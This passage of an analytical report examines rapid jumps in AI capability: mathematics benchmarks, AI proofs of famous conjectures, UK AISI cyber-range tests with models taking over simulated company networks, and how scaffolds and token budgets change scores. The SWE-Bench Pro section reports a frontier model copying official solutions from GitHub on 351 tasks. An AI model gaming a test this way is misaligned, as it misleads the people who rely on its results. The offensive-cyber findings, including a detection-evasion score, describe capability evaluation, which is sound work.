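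The rise from 13% to 88% in eight months is one of the steepest on record, but it doesn't require a jump in underlying ability. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 on the ECI and Fable 5 scored 162.5, and a test with a slope of 0.32 would turn that 12-point difference into the same rise. This also shows that the illustrative slope of 0.3 is realistic, although the check is partly circular because FrontierMath scores feed into the ECI.

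The test also changed between those two scores. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 deleted problems out of the original 50 in Tier 4. If all these errors caused right answers to be marked wrong, no model could have scored more than 62% on the old version, and GPT-5 Pro's 13% would have been about 21% of the sound problems. This adjustment lowers the implied slope to about 0.27, but most of the rise remains.

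Extra computation is unlikely to explain much of it either, because the record of 13% already involved heavy computation. Epoch had tested GPT-5 Pro by hand in a web app with web search, alongside two other models that also use a lot of computing power per question. Epoch's usual procedure caps each attempt at a million tokens.

Contamination is a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. In October 2025, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. But five of the eight problems that models had solved were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, so the early scores do not seem to have come from access to the problems. Anthropic's score of 88% is further evidence against contamination, because Anthropic did not have that access.

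Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025 models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, though no single model could solve that many reliably. These occasional successes were an early sign of the later rise, because reinforcement learning can build on them. About a year and a half after the benchmark's launch, Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the Tier 3 problems to remain too hard for AI for several years.

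Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions across mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities, rose more gradually. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes scores that were often below 10% in early 2025 and above 40% for models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 by June 2026. Successive generations of models scored in between. At the ECI's recent pace, this rise corresponds to a slope of only about 0.1, which fits the expectation that scores change more smoothly on tests covering many unrelated subjects.

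The latest scores are higher partly because the models had tools. Fable 5 reached 63.8% with tools, and its successor Fable 5.1 reached 65.0%, so comparing these scores directly with the earlier ones would overstate the pace of improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored only 57.2%, although it leads on FrontierMath.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of two settings

ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles twice as models caught up with them. On the second version, the score of OpenAI's models rose from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 to 54.2% with GPT-5.2 Pro. The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline.

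When the test launched, every frontier model scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the news report *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and, on 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September. Intermediate models scored between the first and last results, but the whole rise took less than six months.

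The general trend explains much less of the rise here than on FrontierMath. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring, and the ECI record rose by only about four points between April and September. So small a gain in general ability would lift a score from 0.43% to 62.7% only if the test had a slope of around 1 or more. The comparison is loose because the score measures efficiency as well as success, but it suggests that models improved faster at this kind of task than overall.

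Test settings can also raise a score sharply. ARC Prize uses a deliberately plain scaffold so that it can compare models from different companies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

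GPT-6 Astra gained even more from similar settings, scoring 99.9% compared with at most 62.7% in the plain scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost $26,000, so extra spending does not explain the higher score. In the plain scaffold, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort. With OpenAI's settings, reasoning effort made almost no difference, and Astra scored 96.7% even when it was set to "none".

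OpenAI's launch table compares Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score comes from OpenAI's own settings and the second from ARC Prize's plain scaffold, so the gap reflects both a better model and a change in the test. When both models use the plain scaffold, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. That comparison may also be unfair, because deleting earlier reasoning, as the scaffold does, does more harm to the performance of a model trained to rely on it. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether features missing from the older OpenAI interface gave Claude an advantage in the official test.

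ARC Prize considers Astra's result a "step-function change" in frontier models. The plain-scaffold scores are evidence that models really did improve quickly over the summer, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement happened between the last two models. The better settings are more relevant to users because OpenAI deploys the model with them. A planner who watched only the official scores in July would have underestimated what people could already do with GPT-5.6 Sol.

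### From competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis

An open mathematical problem is either solved or unsolved, so a series of failed attempts doesn't show how close AI is to a solution, as a benchmark score between 0% and 100% might. Since 2024, AI has gone from competition problems to some of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
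| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard |
| 20 May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart |
| 19 July 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presents a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5 |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI model solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down |
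| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI releases hundreds of results at once, including proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate algorithms |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge, working with Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers |
| 23 November 2026 | Anthropic and then OpenAI release proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem |

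The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the Unique Games and VP ≠ VNP proofs on his blog. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

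Smooth growth in ability can produce such a sequence, since each problem is solved on a single date even if the chance of solving it has been rising for months. The number of attempts also matters. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a result, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts at the same problem are rarely independent, as METR's runs showed, so a developer may do better by trying hundreds of different problems. Lean makes this practical because rejecting failed proofs with it takes little effort. Without such a checker, someone would have to find the one good answer among a thousand.

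Anthropic described one attempt in unusual detail. In August 2026, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. In a second session, about 60 copies of the model worked together for a day and a half. They did not prove the hypothesis but raised the share of the relevant zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

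### What earlier measurements could have shown

A collection of open problems allows partial scores, which a single problem does not. By late May 2025, a team using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had tried 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The system made small improvements on the best known results for 23 of them, matched 36 and fell short on the other eight. In January 2026, Epoch AI announced a benchmark of unsolved problems in *FrontierMath* and judged that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture followed within four months.

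Another test in June 2026 used ten problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research. The best model got six or seven basically right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). These results gave good reason to expect AI to contribute to research mathematics in 2026, but much less reason to expect it to solve the most famous problems that year.

Anthropic did not expect the techniques in its August result on the Riemann zeta function to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before. The proof came about three months later. After the Navier–Stokes result, experienced forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize problems would be solved by the end of the year.

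Specialists had a closer warning, about six weeks ahead, on 6 October with the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the full one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł's view that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

Famous successes are weak evidence about the pace if nobody knows how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, recount Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures, often without disclosing the cost or how much mathematicians guided the work. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. To deal with the first three problems, they fixed a list in August 2026 of 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom,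 who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose them as the most difficult and interesting ones left. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. By 29 October, however, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's October release accounted for many of the 17.

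The low score and the later solutions are compatible. The test covered only five models, with a small budget of $300 per problem, and a model that found a correct argument would still fail if it could not write it in Lean. OpenAI did not have to keep to that budget. Claude's August work on the zeta function took 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at OpenAI's price for Astra's output, or about five times the limit, without counting the input.

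The 17 solutions are strong evidence that the recent successes are not just a selection of lucky cases. Bloom chose the problems before anyone had solved them, and he estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. A model could not have memorised the solutions, because none existed, but it could have combined known methods. The mathematician Alexander Dunn called the quasi-Riemann proof a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". That makes the proof less of a conceptual revolution, but the ability to find it is still new.

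The timing is less certain. OpenAI released its October results together, so months of steady work inside the company may have looked like a sudden step to the public. Human effort also differed between problems. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, the problem may have been closer to solution than most people thought, and the AI-assisted proof would be weaker evidence of a jump in AI ability.

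The hundreds of other results don't depend on that one case. AI's ability to do research mathematics clearly rose very fast during 2026, and the rise surprised people who knew the field. But not every skill improved as much. Epoch's September figures put GPT-6 Astra at a record 170 on its mathematics index and 166 on the general one, a gap equal to three to four months of progress at the recent pace. On software engineering it scored 164, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

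## Government tests of cyber capability

In 2026, AI surprised cybersecurity specialists as well as mathematicians. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tested frontier models since November 2023. In December 2026 it reported that two of them had beaten its hardest hacking test on their first try. Because AISI has measured the same field repeatedly, its record avoids some of the doubts that come with comparing different testers' results. But it has had to replace its tests as models became too capable for them.

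### A time horizon for hacking tasks

AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a time horizon much like METR's. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports horizons at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the 50% METR uses for its headline figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

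AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. This keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that the results understate what models can do. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

A fixed token limit affects what counts as progress. If a new model does the same work with half the tokens, more of its attempts finish within the limit and its horizon lengthens, even if it could do nothing new with unlimited tokens. An improvement that only appears after ten million tokens does not change the horizon.

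### How the estimated pace changed

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. A month later, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the same doubling time for performance in some areas. By then, models could complete half of apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

In February 2026 AISI made a new internal estimate of 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. By the time it described this figure in its May post, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already gone well beyond the new trend. A later AISI study, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found still shorter doubling times, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...*

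| AISI estimate | Doubling time | Growth if sustained for a year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| February 2026, 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 6-fold |
| Mid-2026, 2.5 million tokens | 67 to 91 days | 16- to 44-fold |
| Mid-2026, 50 million tokens | 40 to 50 days | 160- to 560-fold |

AISI fitted these trends to different sets of models, so the table exaggerates how much the pace changed in a few months. The February estimate starts with the first reasoning models. If the November estimate included earlier models, it averaged a slow period with a fast one, and part of the difference comes from the choice of starting date.

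The February figure does not depend on one unusual model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that an outside study by the firm Lyptus Research found a similar change. Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, and ten professional security experts helped test the tasks.

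The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are harder to interpret because both models reached the top of the scale. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time within the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five every time within the limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. Both models were clearly above the trend, but they failed too rarely for the test to show how many months ahead they were. AISI left open whether the results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

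### Simulated company networks

A real attack combines many skills, which short tasks test one at a time. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the puzzles AISI had been using lacked realism and complexity and did not represent defensive monitoring well. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack safely.

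One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network with about 20 machines. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders, and is not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports the first complete success on this network. The table gives the main results since then.

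| Network | Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 3 of 10 |
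| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | all 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The first success looks less abrupt when measured in steps. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model and the next best in April, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, though it never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three in ten attempts.

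GPT-5.5's result, about three weeks after Mythos Preview's, made it less likely that one company had found a technique that others lacked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one model family.

The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial control systems. Within weeks, a newer checkpoint (a copy saved at another point in the model's development) completed it. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release. A planner who tracks only new releases could miss such a change.

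### The result on Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder networks, because ones without defences could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Security specialists from the firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls than earlier ones and, unlike them, no route deliberately planted for an attacker to find.

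The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they finished. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

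AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Constantin reports that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC stated its own assessment in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September, so the ability was probably about three months old when the result became public.

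The limits of the test are substantial. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary user could not have repeated the exercise with the public versions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits from AISI's technical report:

- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks or responding to them.
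- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.
- A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The configuration mistake mainly affects how hard the test was, because it let the models skip a stage that AISI had meant them to complete first. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the mistake cannot explain the difference between the models. The other limits concern how well the result applies to real companies. Some real networks would be harder to attack because people defend them, and others would be easier because they contain old, neglected machines.

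AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". A model can reach the Critical level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Whether a model meets this standard depends heavily on what counts as hardened. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

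### How the token budget changes the pace

AISI's estimates of how quickly cyber capability is improving depend on how many tokens it lets a model use. This mattered less until late 2025, because most models got stuck early and largely wasted any extra tokens. AISI and Irregular then tested models released before and during November 2025 with much higher token limits. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about another 8% of its tasks.

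Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about five and a half points. At that rate, the model would succeed about 18% of the time with ten million tokens. A regulator could classify it as harmless or dangerous depending on which budget the tester chose.

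Larger budgets help because longer tasks need more tokens. According to The Decoder, AISI compared human working time with the tokens agents used on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions. No model AISI tested for that study completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low token limit therefore makes models fail many long tasks that they have the skill to finish. There are large exceptions, such as the eight-hour tasks that Mythos Preview finished within 2.5 million tokens. AISI expects that the minimum number of tokens needed may fall as models improve.

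Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best cyber horizon from about two hours to 14, according to The Decoder. That sevenfold increase equals 2.8 doublings, or roughly six to eight months of progress at the pace AISI measured with the lower limit. If AISI had changed its limit between two models, the second could have appeared more than half a year ahead of trend without being any more capable. The Decoder reports that Lyptus found a similar effect, with a horizon of 3.1 hours at two million tokens and 10.5 hours at ten million.

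The larger budget also makes the trend steeper, because newer models gain more from it than older ones. If extra tokens double an old model's horizon but multiply a new model's by seven, the ratio between the two horizons grows 3.5 times, and a trend line through them rises faster. AISI considers the doubling time to depend partly on the budget and now tests models at several budgets.

The higher budgets are usually the better guide for defenders, because attackers are not bound by a tester's limit. Even at 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. But the steepest figures in the table come from few models over a short period, which is too little evidence to extend a 40-day doubling time for a year. Extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, as in hacking or programming. On a set of medical questions, it brought no gain beyond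 the standard budget.

### Whether this was a jump, a steeper slope or a threshold

The evidence that the slope changed is strongest from late 2024 to early 2026. Several models contributed to the 4.7-month estimate, Lyptus found a comparable change with different experts, and METR's software horizons grew faster over much the same period.

Cyber capability may also have made a one-off jump in spring 2026. Mythos Preview scored well above the trend on AISI's cyber tasks, but adding it to METR's software results only shortened the doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months, by AISI's calculation. The model may have improved more at hacking than at software work in general, or it may be that METR's tasks were also too short to measure it properly. The faster rates from mid-2026 could reflect either a lasting speedup or a one-off jump, since a jump near the end of a short series also makes a fitted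 line steeper.

A smooth rise in ability could produce much of the clearest apparent jump, on Zero Energy, where the success rate went from zero to 100% between two generations. Eleven successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had ten attempts, its failures are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. GPT-6 Astra was about five points ahead of it on the ECI, and on a test with a slope of 0.44, that lead would raise the success rate from 26% to 76%. FrontierMath's hardest problems had a slope of about 0.3, so 0.44 is steep but not implausible.

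But those limits are the most favourable to a smooth rise. With more typical estimates of 8% and 92%, the slope would have to be about 1, as steep as on ARC-AGI-3. General progress probably does not explain the whole result, and the models' ability to carry out long attacks seems to have grown faster than their overall ability. A larger token budget is not an obvious explanation either. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed on The Last Ones in April.

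Irregular's narrower tests also suggest that the improvement was uneven. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws. Those scores were too close to the maximum to show how large the gain was. On evading detection, where there was plenty of room to improve, the score rose only from 51% to 52%. Zero Energy had nobody watching the network, so models could succeed there without getting much better at evasion. The rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models is therefore a poor guide to when AI will succeed against a network with alert defenders.

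## Abilities found after a model's release

AISI found hacking skills in existing models by giving them more tokens. The models had those skills at release, but nobody had measured them. People may therefore not learn what a model can do until weeks or months after its release.

Testing accounts for part of the delay. ARC Prize, for instance, allows itself up to 30 days after a release to publish its scores. Longer delays arise because people have to work out how to use a model well, which researchers call elicitation. They may build a better scaffold, let the model compute for longer on each problem, train it further, or try it on tasks nobody had given it before.

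### What a better method is worth in months

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. It compared the techniques by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would bring the same improvement. One example was Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was at least 20.

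Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. The increase in compute needed to run the model ranged from zero to more than a hundredfold.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fivefold gain from a scaffold equals about 8 months of progress (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7 years), and a twentyfold gain equals almost 16 months. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, the fivefold gain equals less than 6 months.

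The size of the surprise also depends on when people find the technique. Suppose a company releases an on-trend model in January and outsiders find the fivefold technique in April. The January model can then do what forecasters expected of a model released in September. If nobody finds the technique until the following January, the January model only reaches the September level, which newer models have already passed. The surprise then comes from applying the technique to the newest models, which puts them 8 months ahead of the trend.

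These gains are rough estimates because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could only estimate a lower bound from published scores. Each gain also applies only to the test used to measure it. When developers fine-tuned a model on scientific text and had it choose its most common answer, the estimated gain was 6 on a set of school-level word problems and 1.2 million on a harder mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high, and they did not know how gains would combine or change as models grew.

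Developers have since built many of the techniques into their models. Step-by-step prompting led to reasoning models, and most agents now come with tools. The gains from 2023 therefore can't simply be added to a 2026 model's performance. Newer studies measure the remaining gains by running the same model in different scaffolds.

### Large gains on unfamiliar puzzles

ARC Prize (2025) verified one such gain on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of its puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% in a scaffold, built by the company Poetiq, that has the model repeatedly refine its solutions. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31, so the gain came partly from extra computation. Poetiq reported a similar improvement for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq later reached 75% with GPT-5.2, without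 adjusting the scaffold for that model.

If ARC-AGI-2 has the same slope as its predecessor, the rise from 31% to 54% equals about four and a half ECI points, or four months of progress. Soon afterward, a newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% without Poetiq's scaffold.

The gains on ARC-AGI-3 were much larger. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had each scored 0.5% or less on these games in ARC Prize's plain scaffold. In July 2026, *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold that records every move and its result in a log file, which the model can search with code. With this scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.4%. Opus 4.6 was five months old by then, and no model had an official score above 7.8% until 24 July.

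The log accounts for only part of the improvement. Fox and colleagues used the public games, which scaffold designers can study, whereas the official scores come from private games. They also let the models write and run programs, which the plain scaffold does not. Adding the log raised scores by 16 to 21 percentage points compared with an ordinary coding agent on the same games.

Some of these gains are specific to the games used for practice. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models built their own scaffolds (also called harnesses) and could revise them after seeing results from five practice games. Across 27 attempts, scores improved by an average of 5.6 points more on the practice games than on games held out for testing. Other gains seem to come from a better way of playing. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 65.8% of ARC-AGI-3 levels with a scaffold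 and 25.8% without one. It did equally well when the researchers wiped its saved notes.

### Small differences between coding agents

According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on a model's score on this benchmark.

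Three other studies cover newer models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a bare command-line scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tests two models in three open-source agents on 50 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tests three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The table shows each model's lowest and highest scores.

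| Model | Study | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Center for AI Safety | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Center for AI Safety | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Center for AI Safety | 37.4% | 52.1% | 15 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Vats and Golev | 48% | 50% | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Vats and Golev | 38% | 46% | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Dan and colleagues | 95.6% | 96.6% | 1 |
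| Kimi K3 | Dan and colleagues | 96.0% | 97.7% | 2 |
| Inkling | Dan and colleagues | 84.1% | 91.6% | 8 |

The two smallest OpenAI models gained the most. GPT-5.4 nano in Codex scored slightly higher than the full GPT-5.4 in the bare scaffold. But the Center for AI Safety used the original SWE-Bench Pro, and Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. They also found that a frontier model with internet access had copied official solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks. Such flaws could make one scaffold score higher than another for reasons unrelated to skill.

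On the repaired version, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already scored too close to 100% for a better scaffold to help much. Token use differed far more than scores did. Vats and Golev found that one agent used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. A scaffold that uses fewer tokens may therefore bring an ability to many more users without extending what the best models can do.

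The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent change in real-world ability came from Codex and from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It says METR's time horizons miss this change because METR uses its own scaffolds. A commenter from METR replied that it had tested both products.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Code with a simple scaffold for Opus 4.5, and Codex with a more elaborate one for GPT-5. In random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat the simple scaffold 50.7% of the time, and Codex beat the more elaborate one 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code hardly changed its time horizon.

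This is good evidence that METR's choice of scaffold had not hidden a large jump on METR's own tasks. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because METR's agents work alone, while people usually check on a commercial agent as it works.

Switching coding agents changes little in these studies because every agent lets the model run commands, see the results and try again. A better scaffold could help much more on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize's plain scaffold withheld tools and much of the model's earlier reasoning. Hidden ability is therefore probably greatest in tasks that nobody has yet built a decent scaffold for. Benchmarks are a poor guide to these tasks because testers have usually given them little attention too.

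### More computation and further training

Extra computation can reveal ability without any new software, as it did for o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and for AISI's hacking tasks. Davidson and colleagues give an early example from AlphaCode, a system that writes many programs for each problem and picks the most promising. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts, though the larger version had used about 100 times as much training compute. If training compute grows tenfold a year, the extra attempts more than made up for two years of growth.

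Planners can foresee this kind of hidden ability more easily than most other kinds. A tester can run a model at several budgets and use the rise in score to estimate what a user with a larger budget would get. The ability also spreads gradually, because few people will pay for a million attempts until the price falls. Testers can't make a similar estimate for a scaffold that nobody has invented.

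Fine-tuning needs access to the model's parameters or a training service from its developer. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer cannot control what others train it to do. Davidson and colleagues describe models that wrote their own programming puzzles, tried to solve them, and trained on the solutions that worked. This training used 0.04% of the original compute and gave a gain of more than 22. ARC Prize describes a later system, SOAR, which trains a language model on records of its own attempts at ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. SOAR raised the performance of open-source solutions to as much as 52%.

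Some fine-tuning spreads existing abilities to weaker models without extending the frontier. For example, a small model can learn from a larger one's detailed answers, but the strongest model has no better model to learn from. This spread still matters for misuse, because an ability that once required an expensive, monitored model becomes available in a cheap one.

### Old models and newly discovered software flaws

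Users can also find an important use for a model that its developer never tested. The security company AISLE has used a range of available models to find and fix software flaws since mid-2025. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, reports more than 180 flaws that outsiders have confirmed in over 30 projects, including all 12 flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

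On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. AISLE took two of Anthropic's showcase examples, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest model used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

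A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, was much harder, and only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recovered the full chain of reasoning behind it. METR had added that model to its time horizons in August 2025, eight months before Anthropic's announcement.

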